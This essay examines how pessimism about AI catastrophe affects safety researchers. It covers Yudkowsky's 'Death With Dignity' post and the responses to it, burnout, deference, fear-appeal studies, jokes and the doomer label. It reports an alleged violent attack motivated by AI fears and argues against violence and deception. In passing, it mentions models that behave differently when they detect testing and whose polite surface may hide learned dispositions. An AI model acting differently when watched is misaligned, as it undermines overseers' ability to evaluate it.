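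Some people stop working on the problem. One reader said he was just cultivating his garden because he lacked an idea good enough to convince Yudkowsky. Nearly half of Greenberg's respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, but nobody has counted how many people left AI safety because they had lost hope.

### A change of plan or despair

MIRI's leaders were discouraged, but they compared their new plan with the alternatives, named the evidence that had changed their minds, and did not exaggerate the plan's chances. A researcher in despair drops her project without comparing it with anything, and says that nothing works when she knows only that her last three attempts failed.

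The researcher whose method for making AI systems honest kept failing might guess that another year on it would add 0.001 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, and that a year advising legislators would add 0.003. Both numbers are rough, but if she trusts their ranking, she has a reason to switch to advising legislators, whatever her mood. If her answer for both is "basically zero", she has reason to check whether she has estimated anything or only described how she feels.

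A researcher who has lost hope in an approach can also ask what news would bring her back to it. MIRI had an answer in 2022, when it was still promising to find money for anyone whose alignment ideas seemed to offer a shred of hope. If she can't imagine any result that would change her mind, she is probably not basing her view on results.

A new plan also tends to look better than an old one because nobody has tried it. She has watched her experiments fail for four years but has never seen a committee reject her amendment. She should be as sceptical about the legislators as she now is about her method.

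The opposite mistake is to stick with a failing plan because the stakes are high. A reader of Yudkowsky's post described a man who devotes his life to building a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. Evidence mounts that it won't work, but he can't give up on something so important. If he did, he might build a flying car instead. High stakes are a reason to search hard for a plan that works, but they don't make his current plan more likely to succeed.

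### Reckless and violent acts

Someone who thinks everything is already lost may take risks she would otherwise refuse. In a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 92% of volunteers preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble's average loss was larger. The money was imaginary, and preferring a gamble is far from hurting anyone. But the result gives some reason to worry about people who feel sure of losing everything.

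Yudkowsky argues that extreme, unethical acts would not save the world, and gives the example of robbing a bank to help the poor. Someone who thinks only about the money and the poor will see a benefit, and will miss the arrest, the harm to everyone who relies on banks, and the disgrace to the cause. He advises people who don't naturally think of such effects to stop calculating and follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He also says that his ethics are not for sale "at the price point of failure", since a crime that leaves the world just as doomed as before achieves nothing.

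He rejects lying for similar reasons. Safety researchers who exaggerated humanity's hopes might attract more money and supporters for a while. But if a real chance of survival appeared, people would have to trust one another quickly, and they would have no reason to trust anyone who had deceived them.

A reader objected that breaking a moral rule would be justified if it improved humanity's odds by even one part in 100,000. Others replied that people judge such small effects badly and often get the direction wrong. Suppose an act seems to raise the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of discrediting everyone who works on AI risk, which would lower the chance of survival by 0.1 points. The overall effect, in percentage points, is

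0.001 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.009

Nobody could estimate these figures well, and a desperate person is likely to leave out the second one altogether.

A weakness of Yudkowsky's main reply is that it can persuade only people who accept the forecast that violence won't help, whereas a rule against killing applies whatever anyone predicts. Even if everyone is going to die in ten years, a person killed today loses those ten years, so there is still something left to lose.

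Ladish says that most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, so they don't count as outs. One reader answered that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment. If one rash act undid the work of 500 people, a slogan would have to inspire more than 500 people to do good work for every person it led to commit such an act. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, because Japanese courts convicted members of the cult over a 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground that killed 13 people and injured thousands.

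In April 2026 prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder and arson after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The authorities allege that he meant to kill Altman because of his views on the risks of AI, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack. It said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server, had received a warning from a moderator, and had no other involvement, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The case had not gone to trial by July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and details about the man's mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

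Even if the prosecutors are right about the motive, the accused man may not have been hopeless. An essay that The Decoder attributes to him rejects lying back and letting extinction happen, which suggests he believed people could still do something. A single untried case can't show whether fear of AI makes violence more likely, especially when many people share the fear and hurt nobody.

PauseAI argues that frightened people with no peaceful way to act are more likely to act alone. That is plausible, and a reason to welcome them into lawful campaigns where others would notice if they began to talk about violence. Yudkowsky also opposes keeping quiet to avoid panic. He tried that for years and thought it achieved little.

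### What an emergency should change

Desperate people are much more likely to wear themselves out than to attack anyone. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, had met people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because they considered AI an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she asks how long the emergency will last and how well anyone knows what to do about it.

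Skipping a night's sleep may make sense if the crisis will be over in five hours, but not if it will last a year. A woman can sensibly exhaust herself for months in a dull job if she is sure the extra shifts will save her home. But when nobody knows what will help, people's health, friendships and general skills are more likely to be useful than whatever they would get by sacrificing them.

Salamon thought the greatest danger from AI might come within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and that nobody had a good understanding of how to prevent it. She therefore opposed burning out over a machine learning internship that might not matter, or giving up on love and children. She conceded that her advice about love and children was probably the hardest to justify, but suspected that people who set aside their deepest wishes find it harder to care about anything. In *AI: Practical Advice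 for the Worried*, Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from the nuclear threat. He thinks a small but real risk of annihilation should not radically change people's lives unless their actions affect the risk.

Many people in the field, like Coxon's former colleagues, now expect less time. Even so, a frantic effort pays off only over a short period. Suppose a researcher normally does one unit of work a month. If she pushes herself, she does 1.5 units a month for four months, then burns out and manages 0.5 a month:

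| Time passed | Steady pace | Frantic start, then burnout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 6 |
| 8 months | 8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 12 | 10 |
| 24 months | 24 | 16 |

The sprint is worth it if the decisive moment comes within eight months and she already knows which work will matter. Over two years, she would get a third less done and be exhausted when a new model or law required a different plan.

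An emergency can also improve how someone lives. Salamon had heard of people who came close to death and suddenly saw what mattered to them. Fear of AI might similarly lead a researcher to see her friends now, or to drop a safe project for one that could teach her something new. Salamon suggests judging the effect of the alarm by how she lives. It has probably done her good if she exercises, keeps her home pleasant and still gets curious about things. But if she lives on stimulants and says she has no time to read a textbook, she is using up strength she will need later.

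One reader realised from the essay that he found emergencies attractive because they involve no awkward trade-offs. In a fire, he would do whatever he could to put it out. Being certain of doom can appeal to people in a similar way, because it spares them from comparing plans that all look poor.

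## Whether senior researchers' pessimism harms junior ones

Newcomers to AI safety cannot easily check a senior researcher's forecast, and they may have joined the field because of that researcher's essays. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, which told readers to improve humanity's odds without expecting to win, therefore affected people who had never met him. It is the best-documented example of senior pessimism reaching junior researchers, because so many readers described their reactions in the comments.

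### How readers took "Death With Dignity"

One reader wrote that the post had "literally brought me to tears" and asked for guidance on living with the idea of doom. This reader guessed, without data, that such thoughts badly hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers. Another reader, told that people can face reality without feeling terrible, replied that they couldn't do that at will and were going drinking.

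A third reader felt they were "going crazy" because so many people had voted for the post. They could not see how it would make anyone happier or more productive, and asked its supporters why they had voted for it. Several said that it was true and useful. One disagreed with Yudkowsky, putting the chance of success at about 30%, but wanted people to state their beliefs openly. Another voted for it because they wished they could give him a hug that helped, and voting was the closest they could get.

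The post also led people to try alignment research. One reader, who had been studying a proposal for getting AI systems to reveal what they know, decided to try it after realising that nobody had a workable plan. Someone in the same exchange, probably the same person, set aside four days to see whether they could make any progress. They lived in Europe, knew of no suitable employer there, and expected the work to remain a hobby.

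Many readers applauded when a pseudonymous commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected the goal of helping humanity die with dignity, in a reply that began "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU felt that pursuing this goal meant giving up, whatever the odds, and did not expect to fight nearly as hard for it. The commenter planned instead to think carefully, play some rousing anime soundtracks and get to work.

These replies show that the same post made some people despair and others change careers. They can't show how common either reaction was, because unmoved readers had little reason to comment. Most people also replied within days, and nobody checked how they felt a year later.

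The effect of Yudkowsky's pessimism is hard to separate from the effect of how he presented it. He published the post on April Fools' Day, under a title announcing a new strategy for MIRI, and ended it with a mock denial. One critic knew three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about the post, and called its mixture of sarcasm and sincerity mean-spirited. A colleague of Yudkowsky's later explained, with his approval, that the pessimism was sincere and that only the title and the denial were jokes. Trying to work out whether he meant the forecast may have distressed some readers more than the forecast itself.

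### Distress and lost motivation

Distress may not reduce motivation, since a frightened person may work harder while a calm one stops. AI_WAIFU described no distress but expected the slogan to reduce motivation. Another reader felt more motivated by the thought that they, their family and any future children would die soon, and considered leaving a well-paid job to look for ways to prevent it. Someone else felt calmer after reading something frank.

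A climate activist who belonged to the protest group Scientist Rebellion wrote in the thread that members had become so depressed they could no longer act. The group came to see this as a main threat to its work, and began asking members which useful tasks gave them energy and which they could keep up for another ten years. The activist said the approach was working, and that people could find hope that leads to action without being optimistic. This is one member's report, without figures, but it suggests that a movement can look after its members without telling them the problem is small.

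Accepting a senior researcher's estimate can also make a junior researcher's own results seem smaller. One commenter imagined an excellent result in alignment research that might lower p(doom) from 20% to 10% for one person and only from 99% to 98% for another. The odds of survival roughly double in both cases, but the probability of survival rises by ten percentage points in the first and by one in the second. A student who moves from 20% to 99% because a famous person did will therefore find the same experiment much less rewarding, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

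### Borrowing a number without the reasons

When asked why they had voted for the post, one reader praised MIRI's reasoning and said that if Yudkowsky and MIRI expected this future, "then that's what I think is the mainline scenario". Deferring like this is often sensible. Patients rely on oncologists, and a newcomer with ten hours to spare cannot redo twenty years of thinking. It becomes a problem when the expert is badly calibrated or the newcomer adopts the expert's estimate without learning the reasons for it.

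Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) was written largely in response to the post. Garfinkel thought many people were more frightened than they needed to be, and he worried most about new members, who knew least about the range of opinion. He asked readers to give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about AI risk for a long time, though he did not ask them to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments.

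Garfinkel's case rests on Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would probably lead to extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admitted picking the examples because they were bad, and he gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something in his essay.

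In reflections he added to the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded that he had not properly defended his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved. He still thought deference was powerful, because "Death With Dignity" had caused a stir without any substantial new arguments, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect under another author's name. That inference is reasonable, but readers also learned from the post that the founder of the field had lost hope, which only Yudkowsky could have told them.

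An alignment researcher replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often made no bold claims. The researcher thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been unusually good at finding such ideas. Garfinkel answered that the community already took AI risk seriously, and that it now mattered whether the risk was 5% or 99%. A newcomer can accept both points by relying on Yudkowsky more for choosing what to read than for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

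The weight she gives him makes a large difference. Suppose that her own reading suggests 10%, as does the average of the other experts she trusts, while Yudkowsky says 99%. If she gives half the weight to him and half to everything else, she ends up at about 55%:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 99% = 54.5%

If he is one voice in ten, she ends up at about 19%:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 99% = 18.9%

She may not notice that she has chosen the first set of weights. His essays might simply be the only ones her friends discuss.

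Even an accurate estimate of the chance of catastrophe is a poor guide to what to do. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether his pessimism came mostly from expecting dangerous AI within ten years, or whether he would be nearly as pessimistic if researchers had 15 or 20. If time is the main obstacle, a law that delays AI by five years could be very valuable. But if 5,000 people working for 15 years would still fail to solve alignment, five more years would add less, and a newcomer might do better to look for an entirely different approach.

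Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, guessed that the difficulty of alignment mattered more to Yudkowsky than the timing. He quoted an earlier dialogue in which Yudkowsky had declined to name years for the arrival of advanced AI, partly because he thought his stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions, and partly because such timelines were "not great for one's mental health".

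### People who leave or never start

Three friends in their last year of computer science at MIT were deciding what to specialise in when they came across the post. One of them reported that it had persuaded two of the three not to work on AI or alignment. A commenter urged them to stop deferring and work out for themselves how they wanted to help. The commenter said they shouldn't treat Yudkowsky as the whole field, because many people in it, including most of those with real AI experience who had a view, thought him wildly overconfident.

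Other people decide against the field because of how its leaders sound. One reader's brother refused to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cultish following. The content writer who spent her days looking up p(doom) estimates had a similar first impression but still worried. People like the brother seldom appear in discussions among AI safety researchers, so researchers see the people a bleak message attracts far more easily than the people it repels.

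On the other side, a commenter who had talked to some newcomers said they would not be surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the post. Many had apparently assumed that MIRI was on track to solve the problem. If so, admitting failure drew in people whom an encouraging progress report could not have. But OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the same period, and some of these people would surely have entered the field anyway.

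Recruitment could matter a great deal in so small a field. Another commenter thought that fewer than 500 people had ever worked on alignment and that a rare genius might still turn up. Suppose that each newcomer has a one in 1,000 chance of finding an idea that transforms the field. The chance that at least one of 500 people finds it is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

With 1,000 people, the chance that someone finds the idea rises to 63%. This assumes that they search independently. If a pessimistic leader attracts 500 people who accept his list of hopeless approaches, and puts off 50 who would have tried one of those approaches, the field grows but may become less likely to find the idea.

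Optimism also affects who does the research. One participant in the thread pointed out that the people most hopeful about a line of research tend to stay with it longest, so the overconfident end up doing most of the work. A frank senior critic can counteract this by telling a student that a method has already failed twice. A criticism such as "Your method fails whenever the model can detect that it is being tested" gives her something to fix or a reason to change topic, which "We are all going to die" does not.

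### Whether honesty is owed

Some supporters of the post argued that its effect on morale was irrelevant because LessWrong exists to help people think clearly, not to cheer them up. Yudkowsky thought people had a better chance if they could discuss their situation plainly. One reader argued that falsely telling people alignment is easy may attract researchers, but doing so also suggests to AI companies that they can go ahead because somebody else is taking care of safety.

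A student choosing between a doctorate in alignment and a job near her parents needs her supervisor's honest opinion for much the same reason that patients need the truth about their illness. Patients use it to decide how to spend their time and which treatments to accept, and doctors now generally agree that they have a right to it. Doctors once thought it kinder to keep quiet, and in a 1961 survey of American doctors, about 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them.

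People may also cope with bad news better than those trying to protect them expect. In a trial that Robert Green and colleagues published in 2009, 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease took a test for a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease, which doctors could not prevent. Over the following year, those who learned their results did not differ significantly in anxiety or depression from those who did not. Among those who learned their results, people with the variant were more distressed about the test than people without it. Unlike readers of a forum post, the participants had volunteered to find out, received counselling, and passed a screening that excluded people who were already severely anxious or depressed.

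Medical candour supports answering a student's question truthfully more than it supports announcing a forecast to everyone at once. A good doctor asks how much the patient wants to know, explains what the prognosis is based on, and stays to discuss what to do next. A supervisor could do the same. She owes her student an honest answer, but she doesn't have to bring up her forecast at every weekly meeting.

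Other critics accepted the forecast but disliked the wording. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish objected to the mindset but accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that humanity was very probably doomed. A commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, which might inspire more people without changing the forecast.

It is hard to change the wording without changing the message. In 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed that people tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and half full if it used to be empty, and that listeners infer this history from the wording. Similarly, "outs" suggests that some way of surviving exists, whereas "death with dignity" suggests that none is likely. A speaker who chooses the more cheerful phrase for its effect, without believing what it implies, is being somewhat dishonest.

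Bensinger doubted that any one phrase would suit everyone. He liked both Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky's framing helped people who would otherwise lose sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU's helped those who would otherwise lose the will to work. He advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked, and he would not have recommended "Death With Dignity" to everyone in the field. Readers reacted to the post in opposite ways, which supports his view. But his advice is easier to follow in a private conversation than in a post that thousands of strangers will read. A newly frightened person may also be a poor judge of which attitude is helping.

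Others think the forecast itself is wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. By "unfalsifiable" they mean that no evidence could disprove such predictions, and they complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. They have an obvious interest in the matter. Garfinkel, who has no such company to defend, thinks the risk deserves extremely serious attention, but he also considered near-certainty of doom wrong and potentially very damaging if it spread.

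If the pessimists are wrong, young researchers have suffered for nothing. The pessimists could still have been sincere, but people with large followings would have a duty to be careful as well as honest, by saying how confident they are, which parts of their argument are guesswork, and how many of their peers disagree. Bensinger noted in the thread that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky, but a reader who saw only the post would not have known this.

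### Experiments with frightening messages

Psychologists have tested frightening messages, mostly about health, for decades. According to a common theory, a frightened person asks whether anything would remove the danger and whether she could do it. She deals with the danger if she thinks the answer to both is yes, and otherwise she deals with her fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

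The largest review, which Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published in 2015, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person who got a message with that statement would respond more strongly than a random person in the comparison group about 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a message without it.

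Telling people what they could do roughly doubled the effect of warnings, but warnings without such advice still helped a little on average. Tannenbaum found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. However, a stricter review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people also felt able to respond. Very few experiments qualified, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

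Climate change is closer to AI risk, since one person's effort barely changes the outcome. In a 2024 paper, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented gloomy facts about climate change to arouse negative emotions. It raised people's willingness to share information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Participants could also do a dull task, searching pages of numbers for particular digits, and the organisers paid for a real tree for each page completed. No intervention led people to plant more trees, and several, including the gloomy one, led them to plant fewer.

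If AI safety followed the same pattern, a bleak post would spread widely and persuade few people to do tedious work. The popularity of "Death With Dignity" would be weak evidence of whether it helped. But the tree-planting task took minutes and came straight after the intervention, so some participants may just have been tired. We also can't infer from it what people do over the next year.

Neither body of research applies neatly to someone starting a career in alignment. Most of Tannenbaum's messages asked ordinary people to take an action with a known benefit, such as getting a cancer screening, and they worked better for single acts than for repeated ones. Alignment research takes years of repeated effort. Its value also depends on which problem a researcher chooses, but most of these experiments would count a message as successful even if it made everyone work longer on the wrong one.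 Newcomers have also usually sought out the subject, whereas most participants in experiments read what the investigators gave them.

The research supports telling people about a response that works, but Yudkowsky's message was that he knew of none, so he could not honestly have offered one. He could describe a task that would slightly improve the odds, but no experiment has tested whether that is enough to keep a frightened person from turning away.

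A more modest reply can still be true. When the content writer asked the Effective Altruism Forum how to cope, she was sure she could contribute nothing. Someone with a master's degree in machine learning told her that trying to understand the field, and writing clearly about it as she learned, was valuable in itself. The advice suited her skills, and she could start immediately.

### After the post

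Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar forecast to a much larger audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but the book gives readers more to do. It calls for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence and asks ordinary readers to press their representatives for one. That makes it closer to the kind of warning that worked best in Tannenbaum's review. For a student who wants to do technical research, it may be more discouraging than the post was, because it compares the present state of alignment to alchemy and places its hope in what she can do as a citizen.

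Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke to Congress in September 2026, is well known. People who repeat his figure of a 10% risk within a decade can easily leave out his caveat that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Newcomers in 2026 also hear frightening opinions from people, including the heads of AI companies, who disagree about nearly everything else. Newcomers may therefore depend less on any single pessimist, but they may also find the pessimism harder to question, especially if they are students who don't know which of these people got their views from the others.

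Published reactions from students and research fellows are still mostly individual stories. The 24-year-old who spent nearly a year burned out over one of Yudkowsky's essays and now works on AI safety is probably an example of both harm and recruitment. No published survey appears to have asked fellows how a mentor's pessimism affected them, or traced those who left.

### A trial with new fellows

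An experiment could settle much of this. Training programmes expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 fellowship places in 2026, and most fellows attend introductory talks. Organisers could randomly assign fellows who agree to take part to different versions of a talk by the same senior researcher. She would explain her reasons for worry in every version but give her p(doom) in only half. Half the versions of each kind would also list specific problems that a newcomer could start on. Every version would be true, and all the fellows could read the full talk at the end.

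The investigators would measure anxiety and hours worked, and ask each fellow for a p(doom) and the reasons behind it. If fellows who heard the speaker's p(doom) moved their own towards it but could explain the risk no better than the others, they would be deferring to the speaker. Experts who did not know which talk a fellow had heard could judge the quality and variety of the projects chosen.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, measured in standard deviations, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each of the two groups it compares. For an effect of 0.2, about as large as that of frightening messages without advice, that means

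16 / 0.2² = 400

Comparing all the fellows who heard the number with all those who did not would therefore take 800 fellows, about a third of a year's intake. The same 800 could also be used to test the list of problems. Testing whether the list matters more to people who have heard a frightening number would take about four times as many, or 3,200, which is more than a year's intake. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in the share still working in the field a year later would take about 1,100 people in each group, or nearly every fellow in a year.

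Even that trial would miss people like the two MIT students, who gave up on alignment before applying anywhere. To include them, investigators would have to start earlier, with university reading groups, and randomly assign each group to begin with either a bleak or a hopeful essay about the same risks. They would then have to follow everyone who signed up, including students who came only once.

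## Jokes, the doomer label and unwritten rules about emotion

New fellows learn how to feel about catastrophe from lunch conversations as well as talks, and much of the lunch conversation is joking. In December 2023, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that people in San Francisco's technology scene were asking one another for their p(doom) as an icebreaker, and the answer helps show whose side a person is on.

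The field's oldest running joke, about paperclips, began as a serious argument. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In 2017 the designer Frank Lantz released a browser game in which the player is the machine. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that an Anthropic employee had sent OpenAI thousands of paperclips shaped like OpenAI's logo. The sender was in effect accusing a rival of ending the world, but in a way that everyone could laugh off.

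In December 2022 a Twitter user drew a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for whatever a model has learned from the huge amount of text it was trained on, and the mask stands for the later training that makes it polite. A researcher with a shoggoth sticker on her laptop is admitting that she doesn't know what is behind the model's polite responses. She might find that harder to tell her manager.

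Jasmine Sun, the journalist who interviewed AI company staff off the record, thinks people use such jokes to express things they can't say openly. In her essay *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, she compares Silicon Valley's slang to the words young Chinese people use online when they feel crushed by overwork. Her main example is the "permanent underclass", a joke that anyone without shares in an AI company will be poor forever once machines do all the work. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that most people who make the joke don't literally believe it, but that she had met many young workers who had sought jobs at AI companies because of the worry behind it. About half of a friend's doctoral cohort at Berkeley had decided to finish early for such jobs, though high salaries would have tempted some of them anyway.

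### What gallows humour does

In 1942 the sociologist Antonin Obrdlik published an account of jokes from Czechoslovakia under German occupation. He argued that they kept up people's spirits, drew them together and unsettled the occupiers, whose angry reactions betrayed their insecurity. Jokes can do the first two things for AI researchers, but they can't demoralize a superintelligence. Some researchers are also helping to create the danger they joke about, unlike Czechs who mocked the Gestapo without working for it.

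Experiments suggest that humour can make bad feelings easier to bear. In 2012 Andrea Samson and James Gross showed people upsetting pictures and asked them to find something funny in each one. Both good-natured humour and mockery left people feeling better than just looking at the pictures did, and good-natured humour worked better than mockery. But the volunteers were joking about pictures they would soon forget, and nobody has tested whether jokes relieve a fear that returns every day.

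A joke can also hide how someone feels. Suppose a team is planning a conference for 2032 and one member jokes that booking a room is optimistic. A colleague with the same private fear may laugh and feel less alone. Another, who was crying about that fear the night before, has no easy reply, because a serious answer would spoil the mood. The person who made the joke may be desperate too. He can use it to find out whether it is safe to say more, and pretend he meant nothing if it falls flat. But if everyone just laughs, nobody will ask how he is.

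Written jokes are especially easy to misread. In 2005 Justin Kruger and colleagues asked students to send one another a mix of sarcastic and serious statements. The senders expected their partners to tell which was which 78% of the time. Partners who heard the statements spoken were right 73% of the time, but those who read them in an email were right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. The senders overestimated how well email readers would do because they heard the tone in their own heads and forgot that the readers couldn't.

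### A sincere post on April Fools' Day

Yudkowsky made the tone of "Death With Dignity" ambiguous on purpose. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then adds that it is a preview of what he may need to say later if matters get that desperate. When the confused questioner asks which version to believe, he says to work out what is true and consider nothing else. He explains that he wanted to leave "an easy line of retreat" for people who might otherwise panic.

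People who had read Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier dialogues were less confused by his April Fools' Day post, because he had already talked about dying with more dignity in a dialogue published in November 2021. One critic complained that posting it that day gave him plausible deniability for extreme claims he had hardly supported, and that nobody could tell what MIRI would now do differently.

This complaint prompted Bensinger, then MIRI's head of communications, to write the clarification that Yudkowsky approved. In it, Bensinger went through the possible readings one by one.

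| Possible reading | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky really is this pessimistic | True |
| MIRI has adopted "death with dignity" as its strategy | A joke in the title |
| The post is only a preview for worse times | A joke in the closing answers |
| The chance of survival is literally 0% | Loose wording |
| Everyone on MIRI's research team puts the chance of success below 5% | False |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of dignity | False |
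| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk | False |

He based the fifth row on a survey he had run the year before. Only five MIRI researchers had answered, and their estimates of the chance that AI would ruin most of the future's value were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The critic thanked him but added that it was hard to blame readers for being confused if this was a colleague's best guess at what the post meant.

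The joke made the post hard to interpret and to answer, because readers could miss a sincere warning by laughing or look humourless by arguing with the forecast. In a later discussion, one of his defenders agreed that he shouldn't have framed it as an April Fools' post. For readers upset by the word "dignity", the same person suggested a guide to making a web browser replace it with something sillier.

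### From insult to self-description

People called themselves doomers long before the argument about AI. In the 2000s the word was common on internet forums about "peak oil", where some members expected fuel shortages to bring down civilisation. In 2018 it became the name of a cartoon character, a gloomy young man with a cigarette and a woolly hat. By 2023 technology investors and founders who wanted faster progress were using it as an insult for people who wanted to slow AI down.

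Sun says "doomer" is now the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, though it carries less stigma inside the AI companies, where many of the people it describes work. People who use it as an insult mean a passive pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. She worries that the insult steers impressionable young people away from safety work and towards companies that show off their recklessness, such as a start-up with the slogan "Cheat on everything". She also says that investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have used the label in Washington to link AI safety with "woke" regulation.

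Being called a doomer probably hurts journalists and policy researchers more than technical safety researchers. Sun thinks the technical researchers are fairly well protected, because Hinton and other eminent scientists share their concern and companies find it hard to sell badly behaved models. Journalists and policy researchers have less money and fewer sympathetic colleagues, and may lose credibility if others think they expect AI to cause human extinction. These are the impressions of one well-connected reporter, and nobody has counted the people who avoided the field because of the label.

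Some people call themselves doomers. *Open letter to doomers*, whose writer considers alignment literally impossible, urges anyone who wants to stop AGI to seek out other doomers and talk to them, even if they are not polite or clever. A 2013 paper by Adam Galinsky and colleagues gives some support for using the word this way. It reported that people felt more powerful after applying a derogatory label to themselves, and that observers then saw the label as less negative.

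A group that asks only for a shared belief could be a great relief to someone whose family finds the subject ridiculous. The label can also make her feel that she understands something most people are too foolish or frightened to see. The letter's writer tells one reader that he can't imagine the people he looks up to making such embarrassing mistakes about alignment. He seems to think very few people truly understand the problem. He even calls Yudkowsky, the most famous pessimist in the field, a "conservative accelerationist", because Yudkowsky would eventually build AGI if he thought people could align it.

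A label can make it harder to change one's mind. In a 1999 experiment, Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told children aged five and seven about a girl who liked carrots. Children who heard that she was "a carrot-eater" were more likely to expect her to keep eating carrots, even if her family tried to stop her, than children who heard that she ate them whenever she could. An adult who calls herself a doomer may similarly treat a forecast as part of her character. If her p(doom) falls from 60% to 15%, she still has good reason to worry, but she may have to explain the change to friends she made as a doomer. Those friends may also have helped keep her estimate high. Someone who says "I'm at about 60% this month" has less to take back. The letter's writer admits they may be wrong and asks readers for counterarguments, so the label doesn't always end the discussion.

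### How grim a person should be

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "feeling rules" in 1979 for the unwritten norms about which emotions are proper in a situation. A bride who feels miserable at her wedding feels worse because she believes she ought to be happy. People may respond to these rules by faking the right expression or trying to produce the right feeling. Hochschild later studied flight attendants, whose airline trained them to do both.

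"Death With Dignity" states one such rule explicitly. Yudkowsky advises readers not to run through the streets wailing, and to have any breakdown in their bedroom or with a trusted friend. He reasons that if people who see the danger seem unable to control themselves, outsiders will take the danger less seriously. This advice may be good public relations, but a junior researcher might conclude from it that her colleagues don't want to hear about her fear, and feel she should hide it even from people who could help.

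Soares, who posts as So8res, argued against a different rule in "Detach the Grim-o-Meter", an essay from about 2015. He had met many people who believed they should feel grimmer as they learned how much trouble the world was in, and who felt guilty if they couldn't stay grim for long enough after a distant earthquake. He imagines each person has a grimness meter with perhaps twelve settings. If they match it to the state of the world, it will either stay at maximum for life or swing wildly with news that has nothing to do with their day. He would rather match it to the task in front of them. A researcher can be grim the night before a deadline and cheerful at a picnic the next afternoon, even though humanity's prospects haven't changed. He also recommends dark humour.

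According to a 2014 newspaper report, he put the chance of anyone programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at just 5%.

Some readers found the advice hard to follow. One couldn't detach the meter on command and asked others how they did it. Someone suggested choosing an activity and starting it without first setting aside time to be sad. Someone else thought sadness about the world is useful only if it leads to action, so a person who already gives what she can to charity just adds to the world's unhappiness by feeling worse.

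Yudkowsky and Bloom, who think feelings should match reality, defend painful feelings that fit the facts and don't regard sadness only as a tool. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "should". In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson pointed out that an emotion can fit its object and still be a bad one to have at the time. A joke told at a funeral may be funny even though laughing would be cruel. Grief may likewise fit the prospect of extinction and still not help someone fix a bug. People still disagree about whether someone may put a fitting feeling aside simply because it is unpleasant. Soares would allow it, and Bloom would allow it for an afternoon but not as a way of life. Bensinger would let people use whichever approach works for them, as he advised about "Death With Dignity".

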